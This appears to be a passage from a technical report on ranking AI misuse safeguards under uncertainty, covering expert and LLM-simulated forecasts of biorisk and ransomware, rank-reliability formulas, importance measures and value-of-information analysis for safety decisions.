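For the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert estimate as 0.3% a year, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. In that second scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks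 (attempts to get around a model's refusals) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

These two safeguards closely resemble R and G in the misuse tree. But the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is for both together, so we can't tell from it which one reduces the risk more.

The nine models of cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) come closest to a fault tree. One covers a ransomware attack on a small business. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps, such as breaking in, spreading through the network and encrypting the victim's files.

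They invited 43 security experts to estimate how much AI would help the attackers, and nine accepted. The nine worked only on the small-business ransomware model, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value was within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates. For the other eight models, a large language model (LLM) simulated the experts.

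The human experts disagreed much more on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. They also differed in how much wider their ranges were when their best guesses were far from the group average. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the average for each of the nine experts. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 gave ranges almost as narrow when far from the group as when close to it.

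Murray and colleagues ranked the attack steps by how much AI increases each one's probability of success. They divided the total increase among the steps using Shapley values, a standard method for splitting a total among its contributors. Because the model multiplies its factors, a step's share depends only on the ratio between its mean with AI and its mean without. The shares are calculated from means, so they don't give the probability that a step holds its rank.

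Relying on means affected the results. In some models, AI appeared to make a factor less favourable to the attacker. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates. Narrowing a skewed distribution can lower its mean, so a factor could move down the ranking because its tail was shorter.

Murray and colleagues could have estimated pairwise rank probabilities with little extra work. They drew all the factors in each sample from a single expert, so they only needed to count how often one safeguard ranked above another in those samples. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

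### Where experts disagree

Experts on AI disagree widely about the level of risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The upper end is 14 times the median, and the lower end can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale because it is zero.

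Differences between experts' estimates matter less for a ranking if each expert is consistently high or low. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) suggests that this can happen. It compares two panels of security experts who estimated the probability that an attacker with AI assistance would succeed in developing malware, at five levels of AI capability. One panel's estimates were systematically lower, and the two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but both gave a higher probability at each higher level of capability.

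Experts could easily agree on that order because a more capable AI should help an attacker at least as much as a less capable one. They have no comparable basis for judging whether monitoring or order screening fails more often.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Both groups ranked biological risk below AI and nuclear risk in its likelihood of causing a catastrophe or human extinction, though nobody can yet check whether they were right.

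In other cases, the typical estimates are too similar to rank. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that median harm scores for different AI risks clustered around "substantial", while the experts differed sharply on how probable catastrophic outcomes were. Rankings are especially unstable when medians are similar and experts disagree widely.

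### The forecasting record

A few AI forecasts can already be checked, and the results give reason for caution. Most participants in the FRI study did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had put the annual epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level, five times the baseline. The baseline figure therefore rested on an outdated assumption within months of the survey, even if every expert's conditional estimate was sound.

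In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted the results of a randomised trial by the research group Active Site on how access to LLMs affected laboratory skills. The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity or virology. Participants' estimates of epidemic risk became notably less spread out after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, though some of that convergence may have come from seeing the forecasts.

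Better-informed experts are hard to find. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that useful estimates require people who know both the field at risk and AI development, and that such people are rare. The problem is worse in some fields. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can use decades of incident data, whereas estimates of how much AI would help with biological weapons have to come mainly from expert panels.

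### How many pairs a point ranking gets right

A simple formula estimates how reliable a whole list is. Suppose several safeguards play the same role in a tree, so that ranking them only requires putting their failure probabilities in order. On a scale of powers of ten, let $s_b$ be the standard deviation of the medians between safeguards and $s_w$ the standard deviation of the uncertainty about each one. If both are normal on this scale and the errors are independent, the expected share of pairs in the right order is

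$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{s_b}{s_w}\right)$$

The derivation starts with two safeguards chosen at random. The difference between their medians has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s_b$. The difference between their true values equals the difference between their medians plus an independent error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s_w$. The correlation between the two differences is therefore $r = s_b/\sqrt{s_b^2+s_w^2}$. The point ranking is right when both differences have the same sign. For normal variables with zero means, the probability of this is $1/2 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, which equals the formula above.

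For an error factor EF, $s_w$ = log₁₀(EF)/1.645. The table gives the share for lists with about two-thirds of their medians within a factor of 3 of the centre ($s_b$ = 0.5) or within a factor of 10 ($s_b$ = 1).

| Error factor | $s_w$ | Pairs in the right order, $s_b$ = 0.5 | Pairs in the right order, $s_b$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 83% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 72% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.22 | 62% | 72% |

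Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order, compared with 72% here, so even very uncertain estimates contain some information about the order. But ten safeguards form 45 pairs, so about 13 pairs would still be in the wrong order.

The share is also an average over pairs whose order varies widely in certainty. With $s_b$ = 0.5 and error factors of 10, the order is at least 90% certain for about 12% of pairs and less than 60% certain for 24%. A developer could therefore trust the order of safeguards near opposite ends of the list much more than the order of neighbours.

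The formula treats the medians as fixed and lets the true values vary around them. If the medians are themselves noisy estimates of the true values, part of the spread between them is error. For $s_b$ = 1 and an error factor of 10, accounting for that error lowers the share from 83% to 79%.

A confidence interval around a panel's median is the wrong measure of $s_w$ because it indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. It becomes narrow in a large panel even if nobody knows much about the question. FRI's chart shows 95% intervals of this kind for the median expert forecast. If 46 independent estimates vary as much as a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, the sampling uncertainty of their median corresponds to an error factor of only about 1.5. With $s_b$ = 0.5, using that figure would raise the calculated share from 72% to 93%.

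### Overconfidence and shared bias

Overconfidence lowers the share, while shared bias raises it. If experts' 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, a stated error factor of 3 is really about 15, and the share falls from 83% to 69% when $s_b$ = 0.5.

To allow for a bias shared across one expert's estimates, the analyst can replace $s_w$ in the formula with $s_w\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where ρ is the correlation between the errors for different safeguards. For the overconfident experts, a correlation of 0.8 would bring the share back to 82%, almost the share calculated from their stated ranges. With the correlation of 0.06 from Cooke's panels, the share would be only 70%.

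Whether AI safeguard rankings are stable therefore depends heavily on how much of an expert's error is the same for every safeguard. One of the two malware panels gave systematically lower estimates than the other, which suggests that a substantial part of the error is shared. But both panels estimated the same quantity at five levels of AI capability, and a pessimist would naturally be pessimistic at all five. An expert's errors about refusals, monitoring and physical security are less likely to be correlated.

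### The order of steps in a ransomware attack

The baseline version of the small-business ransomware model contains enough data to apply the formula. For each step, Murray and colleagues give a most likely probability of success and a 90% range, assuming that attackers get no significant help from AI. They based these values on industry data and had a security expert review them. Reconnaissance and preparation always succeed in the model, so nine steps are uncertain.

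| Step | 90% range | Most likely | RAW | Most likely with the best AI of late 2025 | Most likely with AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (running malicious code) | 20–90% | 50% | 2.00 | 61% | 60% |
| Initial access (breaking in) | 25–90% | 60% | 1.67 | 66% | 77% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 50–80% | 65% | 1.54 | 70% | 71% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 25–90% | 70% | 1.43 | 76% | 82% |
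| Impact (encrypting data) | 60–90% | 80% | 1.25 | 82% | 84% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 70–95% | 85% | 1.18 | 81% | 81% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 70–90% | 85% | 1.18 | 91% | 91% |
| Collection (gathering files) | 75–95% | 90% | 1.11 | 90% | 90% |
| Command and control (directing the malware) | 80–100% | 90% | 1.11 | 93% | 93% |

The RAW column and the rank calculations below are not from Murray and colleagues. The last two columns come from simulated experts.

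Because the attacker has to complete all nine steps, the steps tie on FV, and the one least likely to succeed ranks highest on RAW. The defence against malicious code therefore ranks first on RAW.

The ranges are much narrower than an error factor of 10 would give. The widest, for execution, has an upper end only 4.5 times its lower end. But the steps' estimates are also close together. With the most likely values as medians, $s_b$ is about 0.09 and $s_w$ about 0.11 on a log10 scale. The formula gives a share of 72%, the same as when the medians are much more spread out and the error factors are 10.

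It gives only a rough figure here because the ranges differ in width. The probability that a pair is in the right order averages 77% when calculated separately for each of the 34 untied pairs from its own two ranges. Only four pairs reach 90%, and in each of them lateral movement ranks above a later, easier step. Execution ranks first, but the probability that it belongs above initial access is only 62%.

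Ranking by the most likely values may even put some steps in the less probable order. Lateral movement ranks above privilege escalation on RAW because the table gives it a 65% chance of success and privilege escalation a 70% chance. But the range for privilege escalation extends much further down than up. A beta distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles has a median of about 61%, below that of lateral movement. Sampling from beta distributions fitted this way would reverse the two steps' ranks in about 56% of draws. Initial access and privilege escalation have identical ranges, so their order depends entirely on the most likely values.

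Including the victim's decision to pay as a tenth step makes the list look more stable. The most likely probability of payment is 30%, far below the others, and the share given by the formula rises to 79%. Murray and colleagues took the 30% from the companies Chainalysis and Coveware, but a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% of victims had paid and recovered their data. That is above the model's 95th percentile of 50%, and would move payment from first place to second, behind execution. Murray and colleagues suggest that Sophos's respondents may have described their worst incidents. Measurements that cover different kinds of attack can therefore give different orders.

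### Simulated experts

LLMs can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, which makes them attractive for models with many inputs. In the ransomware study, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The LLM estimates also varied less than the human ones, which could make a ranking seem more certain than it is.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. The standard deviation among newer models was 3.4 percentage points, down from 5.5 among older ones. Of the 241 models, 221 usually named loss of control over AI as the main cause of the risk. The models learned from overlapping text and may be repeating the same opinions, so an analyst who counted each one as an independent expert could wrongly conclude that the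 order of causes was almost settled.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers by asking them to predict the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The two leading models they used had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while predicting the other agents' mean success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The central estimates were therefore informative, but the panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

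Giving one model several expert roles adds little variety. In a rerun of the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, but by only 0.5 after the roles were given a summary of one another's answers. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty. Using the final-round spread would make $s_w$ much too small.

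Simulated experts can also agree because they share a mistake. According to the information sheet for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the panelists' reasoning. After they reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An error like this affects only one input, so it would not cancel out when an analyst compares that input with others.

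### How quickly the order goes out of date

AI progress may change the level of a risk more than the order of its parts. The last two columns of the ransomware table provide a limited test of this. They compare the best AI of late 2025 with one that solves every task in the two benchmarks. The most likely probability of a successful attack rises from 1.6% to 4.4%, but execution remains the hardest step for the attacker, as it was without AI. Lower in the RAW ranking, lateral movement overtakes initial access, and discovery overtakes privilege escalation.

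Part of this stability comes from the design of the study. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates for steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, so the estimates for four of the nine steps could not change with AI capability. Even so, the most likely value for exfiltration rose from 85% to 91%, apparently because the fitted distribution peaks higher than the value in the baseline table. That shift is larger than the gap between lateral movement and privilege escalation.

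New AI capabilities could affect safeguards less evenly than they affect these attack steps. A model that writes more persuasive messages might help an attacker deceive a supplier's staff without making model weights easier to steal. The experts would then need to estimate the probabilities again, which can take a human panel months. Simulated panels are much faster. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to a study of sea-level rise, one model's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. But a faster update helps only if the new estimates are good, and the panel still needs evidence about the new model.

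### Replacing guesses with test results

Tests can provide some safeguard failure rates. Developers publish results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, and government institutes run their own tests. Suppose testers make 1,000 staged attempts to obtain forbidden help and the model fails to refuse 30 of them. With the same starting beta distribution as for the explosive valves, the 90% range for the failure rate is 2.2% to 4.0%, an error factor of about 1.3.

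That range applies to attempts like those in the test. Real attackers may be more skilled, more patient or different in other ways. If their success rate could plausibly be three times higher or lower than the testers', the error factor for real attacks is about 3.1, and another 10,000 staged attempts would hardly reduce it. To reduce it, the developer would have to make the test more realistic.

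An error factor near 3 would still be a large improvement on a guess with an error factor of 10. For safeguards with $s_b$ = 0.5, the point ranking orders 72% of pairs correctly when both estimates are guesses, 76% when one has an error factor of 3, and 83% when both do.

Test results are comparable only if the tests are similarly demanding. If one team tries simple requests against the monitoring system while another spends weeks trying to defeat the model's refusals, monitoring may appear more reliable because its test was easier. Using the same set of attacks on both safeguards would remove much of this bias and show how often the two fail together.

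In the Forecasting Research Institute study of the laboratory trial, forecasters associated a doubling of the probability of a human-caused outbreak with a future repeat finding that LLMs increased success fivefold. A larger trial could measure the effect on laboratory success more precisely, but the link between that success and an outbreak would still depend on expert opinion.

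## Deciding what to do with an uncertain ranking

A developer may be unsure which of two failures contributes more to a risk and still have a clear choice of which to work on first. A pairwise probability measures how often one contribution is larger than the other, but the value of an improvement also depends on the size of the difference.

### Halving R or halving W

Suppose the developer in the misuse example can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. One would halve R, the probability that the model fails to refuse, and the other would halve W, the probability of weight theft. To a close approximation, the first lowers the probability of the accident by G × R × M / 2 and the second by G × W / 2. Halving R is therefore better if R × M exceeds W, which is the same comparison as for FV. With independent error factors of 10, halving R is better in only 67% of samples.

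On average, though, halving R prevents about 8 times as much risk as halving W. The median of R × M is 3 times that of W, but the ratio of their means is 8 because R × M contains one more uncertain factor. If the analyst caps every probability at 1, the ratio of the means falls to about 6.7, with a mean of 0.0089 for R × M and 0.0013 for W.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in size. With the caps in place, always halving R prevents on average 7% less risk than picking the better project in every sample would, and always halving W prevents 86% less.

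| Error factor of each input | Probability that halving R is better | Expected benefit of halving R, relative to W | The same with probabilities capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 67% | 8.0 times | 6.7 times |
| 30 | 62% | 25 times | 6.1 times |

A similar level of confidence in the ranking can lead to the opposite decision. Suppose tests have reduced the error factors of R and M to 3, while nobody has studied weight security and W has an error factor of 30. R × M then exceeds W in 69% of samples, but halving W prevents about 1.8 times as much risk on average as halving R × M, because W could be very high.

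The importance measure also has to match the action. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* quotes Regulatory Guide 1.174's warning that a risk ranking may not correspond to the change in risk from acting on the contributors. Halving an event's probability removes half its FV share of the risk, so FV suits this choice. RAW would mislead the developer here because it ranks W far ahead of R.

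### For and against deciding by expected benefit

In classical decision analysis, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025, *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*). If every successful attack does the same harm and the developer is neutral about risk, the best option is the project that prevents the most attacks on average. Counting the samples that favor each project ignores how much the projects differ, since a sample in which they differ by one attack in a million counts as much as a sample in which they differ by one in a hundred.

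The main objection is that the average depends on values the experts know least about. Without caps, 78% of the expected benefit of halving R comes from the 5% of samples in which the route through refusal, monitoring and screening is most probable (above 0.008). How the analyst treats these values can matter more than the experts' estimates. At an error factor of 30, capping the probabilities reduces R's advantage from 25 times to 6 times.

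Deciding by expected benefit also gives higher priority to poorly understood failures. Increasing W's error factor from 10 to 30 roughly triples its mean, even though no one has found a new weakness in the security of the weights. The higher priority is defensible, because a failure nobody has studied could be common and using the median ignores that possibility. But this uncertainty may justify an inexpensive security audit before an expensive improvement.

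The developer can often avoid settling this argument by checking whether the choice changes under other reasonable assumptions. Halving R has the higher expected benefit in every row of the table and also has the higher benefit at the medians, so the upper tail affects only the size of its advantage. When the error factors are 3, 3 and 30, the choice depends on the tail. About two-thirds of W's mean then comes from values above 0.015, or more than one theft in 67 attempts. The developer should ask the security team whether a rate that high is plausible before spending the money.

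### A certain order that hardly matters

An order can also be certain but make almost no practical difference. G never has a lower FV than R, whatever the probabilities. Suppose the median of W is 0.000005, a hundredth of its earlier value, and all the error factors are still 10. Almost all the risk now comes through the route containing both R and G. Halving G would remove 50% of the expected risk, and halving R would remove 49.9%.

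If a report gave only the pairwise probability of 100%, a reader might put screening first, even though halving R would be the better purchase if it were just 1% cheaper. Reporting the two benefits side by side, or their ratio, would make this clear.

### Choosing several projects

When there is money for several projects, working down the importance list until the budget runs out can lead to a poor combination, as Toppila and Salo show in their 2016 paper on risk reduction. For example, a system might have two pairs of identical components and fail if both components in either pair fail. Each component has a 50% chance of failing, and an improvement makes it perfectly reliable. All four components have the same importance, so any two could be chosen from the list. Improving one component in each pair makes the system perfectly reliable, but improving both components in the same pair leaves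 a 25% chance of system failure.

The misuse tree has the same problem on a smaller scale. Once the developer has halved R, halving M prevents only half as much risk as it would have alone. To choose the second project, the developer therefore compares R × M / 2 with W. M is the better choice in only 57% of samples, although its expected benefit is still more than three times W's.

Toppila and Salo apply interval dominance to whole sets of projects, which they call portfolios, and compare how much each set reduces the risk. They then sort the projects into three types:

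- **Core** projects appear in every portfolio that no other portfolio dominates, so the decision-maker should choose them.
- **Exterior** projects appear in none of these portfolios.
- **Borderline** projects appear in some of them, and tighter bounds are most useful here.

Suppose the developer could also pay to halve G, all four projects cost the same, and each probability may be up to ten times higher or lower than its median. If there is money for only one project, halving G dominates the others because G is part of both routes. Halving G is then the only core project and the other three are exterior, so the uncertain order of R and W does not affect the decision. If there is money for two projects, the undominated portfolios are G with R, G with M, and G with W. Halving G is still core, but R, M and W are now borderline, so better estimates of them could help the developer choose the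 second project.

Narrower bounds that lie inside the old ones can remove portfolios from the remaining set but cannot add any. The calculation becomes slow for large models. For the residual heat removal system, the exact method did not finish in reasonable time when the intervals were very wide and a portfolio could contain more than five improvements.

### Importance to risk and importance to uncertainty

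Analysts use the word "importance" for answers to at least three questions:

- Which event contributes most to the risk?
- Which input's uncertainty contributes most to the uncertainty about the risk?
- Which input could change the ranking?

FV and RAW address the first question in different ways. The second belongs to global sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. A variance-based measure gives the share of the variance of the top-event probability *T* that the analyst would expect to remove by learning one input $X_i$:

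$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[T \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

The inner term is the mean of *T* once the analyst knows $X_i$. If that mean varies a lot with $X_i$, learning $X_i$ removes much of the variance of *T*.

A distribution-based measure looks at the whole distribution of *T* instead of its variance:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,E\left[\int \big|f_T(t) - f_{T \mid X_i}(t)\big|\,dt\right]$$

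Here $f_T$ is the probability density of *T* before the analyst learns the input, and $f_{T \mid X_i}$ is the density afterwards. The measure is half the average area between the two curves. It is 0 if learning the input would never change the distribution of *T*, and it cannot exceed 1.

Borgonovo, Apostolakis and colleagues (2003) asked whether the elements of a nuclear risk model that matter most to the risk also contribute most to its uncertainty. They studied the same accident sequence at the Advanced Test Reactor as Borgonovo's later ranking study, and showed that the uncertainty analysis must use parameters because identical components share them. Standard programs calculated importance for basic events, so the team compared the two sets of results indirectly through the events, and directly by calculating FV and the differential importance measure for the parameters.

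In the misuse tree, the three questions have different answers. The table gives $S_i$ for the accident probability and for its logarithm, again with error factors of 10. Only the first column uses probabilities capped at 1.

| Input | Variance of T removed by learning it | Variance of log T removed by learning it | Share of the variance behind the FV order of R and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9% | 20% | One-third |
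| M | 7% | 20% | One-third |
| G | 6% | 48% | None |
| W | 0.4% | 7% | One-third |

Better data on screening would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about the accident probability, measured on a logarithmic scale, but none of the uncertainty about the FV order of R and W. W has little effect on the uncertainty in *T*, but it affects the order as much as R or M does.

The ranking also depends on the scale. G comes first on the logarithmic scale but third on the ordinary scale, where a few very large values of *T* account for most of the variance. Those values usually require several inputs to be high at once, so learning any single input removes little variance, and the first column adds up to only about 21%. An analyst who thinks about rare risks in factors of ten should probably use the logarithm. The distribution-based measure doesn't require this choice, because it has the same value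 for *T* and log *T*.

The percentages in the first column are also averages over what the analyst might learn. If the developer learned that screening always fails, the variance of *T* would become more than eight times as large. The developer would then be less certain of the accident probability by this measure, but the finding would still be valuable.

No single method covers all five purposes of sensitivity analysis listed in *Which parameters are important?* (Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena, 2018). These include finding out whether an input raises or lowers the result, how inputs interact, and whether a change in the inputs would alter the best policy.

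### Importance to a decision

An input can have a large effect on a risk estimate without affecting the decision. Straub and colleagues give the example of choosing among three possible sites for a nuclear waste repository in Switzerland. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some factors may change that probability substantially without changing which site is best. Further geological work should concentrate on the factors more likely to change the choice, even if they have less influence on the probability.

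Many safety decisions depend on whether the total risk is below a limit. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, point out that ordinary importance measures do not show whether an event would change such a decision if it occurred. They combine the risk limit, RAW and risk reduction worth (how far the risk would fall if an event became impossible) into a measure based on the value of information.

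In the misuse tree, the limit determines which events could change the decision. The accident probability at the medians is 0.0002. If the developer accepts anything up to 0.004, the risk can rise by a factor of 20 before the decision changes, so an event with a RAW above 20 would take the risk over the limit if it were certain to occur. Weight theft and refusal failure, with RAWs of about 500 and 25, would therefore change the decision, but monitoring and screening, at 15 and 10, would not. With a limit of 0.001, any of the four would change it.

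Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018) argue in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* that this distinction matters most at the design stage, when the decision-maker needs to know whether a component's failure or success could change the decision from accept to reject. Yet analysts normally use the same importance measures at this stage as they do for a system already in operation.

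### When a better estimate is worth its cost

If the aim is only to get the order right, the value of an estimate is how much it raises the chance of doing so. The developer currently has a 67% chance of naming the right FV order for R and W. Learning any one of R, M and W exactly would raise this to about 74% on average, and learning two to about 83%.

For a decision, the value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome. If $B_a$ is the risk that action *a* would prevent, learning input $X_i$ is worth

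$$V_i = E\Big[\max_a E[B_a \mid X_i]\Big] - \max_a E[B_a]$$

The first term is the average benefit if the developer learns the input's value before choosing an action. The second is the expected benefit of the best action given what the developer knows now. Straub and colleagues credit Felli and Hazen with proposing this quantity as a sensitivity measure in the late 1990s, and Pörn with proposing it for nuclear safety at about the same time. Most of its later development has been in medicine.

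Consider again the choice between halving R and halving W, with the probabilities capped at 1. The developer would now halve R, because the mean of R × M is 0.0089. If an audit established W exactly, the developer would switch to halving W only if W exceeded 0.0089, about 18 times its median, which has a 2% chance. If tests established R exactly, the developer would switch if R was below about 0.011, which has a 24% chance.

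| What the developer learns | Chance that the choice changes | Increase in expected risk prevented |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0 |
| R | 24% | 1.7% |
| M | 23% | 1.6% |
| W | 2% | 1.8% |
| R, M and W | 33% | 7% |

The audit of W would rarely change the choice, but it would when theft is far more likely than expected. Tests of R would change the choice more often but with less gain each time, so the audit and the tests are worth about the same.

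Suppose the developer expects five determined attempts in the next year and estimates that each success would cause $1 billion of harm. Halving R would then be worth about $4.7 million and halving W about $0.7 million. Learning R, M and W exactly would be worth about $340,000, and learning any one of them would be worth between $75,000 and $85,000. A $200,000 audit of weight security would therefore cost more than it is worth if it were used only for this choice, even though the order of R and W is quite uncertain.

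These values are upper limits for real studies, because tests and audits leave some uncertainty. Straub and colleagues also recommend leaving chance events out of the calculation where possible, since no study can reduce the uncertainty about them.

The value of learning an input depends on which options the decision includes. Learning G would not help the developer choose between the two projects, because a change in G multiplies both benefits by the same factor. But if each project cost $2 million and the developer could also do nothing, halving R would be worth its cost only if G were above about 0.09. There is a 47% chance that G is lower, and learning it before deciding would be worth about $520,000.

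Straub and colleagues' worked example shows the same dependence on the options. A decision-maker chooses among three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million, with expected losses of €5.31 million, €0.84 million and €0.12 million. The second has the lowest total, at €15.84 million. Uncertainty about the strength of the first system affects the losses only if the decision-maker buys it. Studying that system's strength is worthwhile only if the results could lead the decision-maker to choose it.

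### What to report

A report on an uncertain ranking should show which orders are reliable and what depends on the unreliable ones. The table lists the items to include, with entries for the misuse tree at an error factor of 10.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure and the decision it serves | FV, for choosing which failure probability to halve |
| Input ranges | Medians of 0.03 (R), 0.05 (M), 0.0005 (W) and 0.1 (G), with lognormal distributions and caps at 1 |
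| Dependence between inputs | Independent; a fully shared bias in R, M and W would raise confidence in the order of R and W from 67% to 78% |
| Structural orders | G is never below another event; R and M always tie |
| Other pairs above 90% confidence | None |
| Group left unordered | R and M against W |
| Expected benefits | Halving R or M prevents about 6.7 times as much risk as halving W |
| Inputs that would settle most | R, M and W equally for the order; G has no effect on it |

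The analyst should choose the confidence level before seeing the results. RAW needs a separate table because its structural orders are different.

The final decision rarely rests on importance measures alone. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* notes that, for changes at a nuclear plant, a panel of experts reviews the results together with qualitative information. The panel can do this properly only if the report states the assumptions behind each ranking.

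A bare numbered list is the clearest sign of a poor report, because its neighbouring places may be no better than a coin toss. An order based on means, with no ranges, is nearly as bad. Readers should also be wary of a report that:

- gives a margin of error that covers only the number of samples
- treats overlapping importance ranges as proof that an order is uncertain
- does not say which inputs share data or an expert
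- uses the same label for permanent ties and for pairs whose order is unknown
- presents the inputs that contribute most to uncertainty as the greatest contributors to risk
- recommends further study of an input without naming a decision that the results could change.
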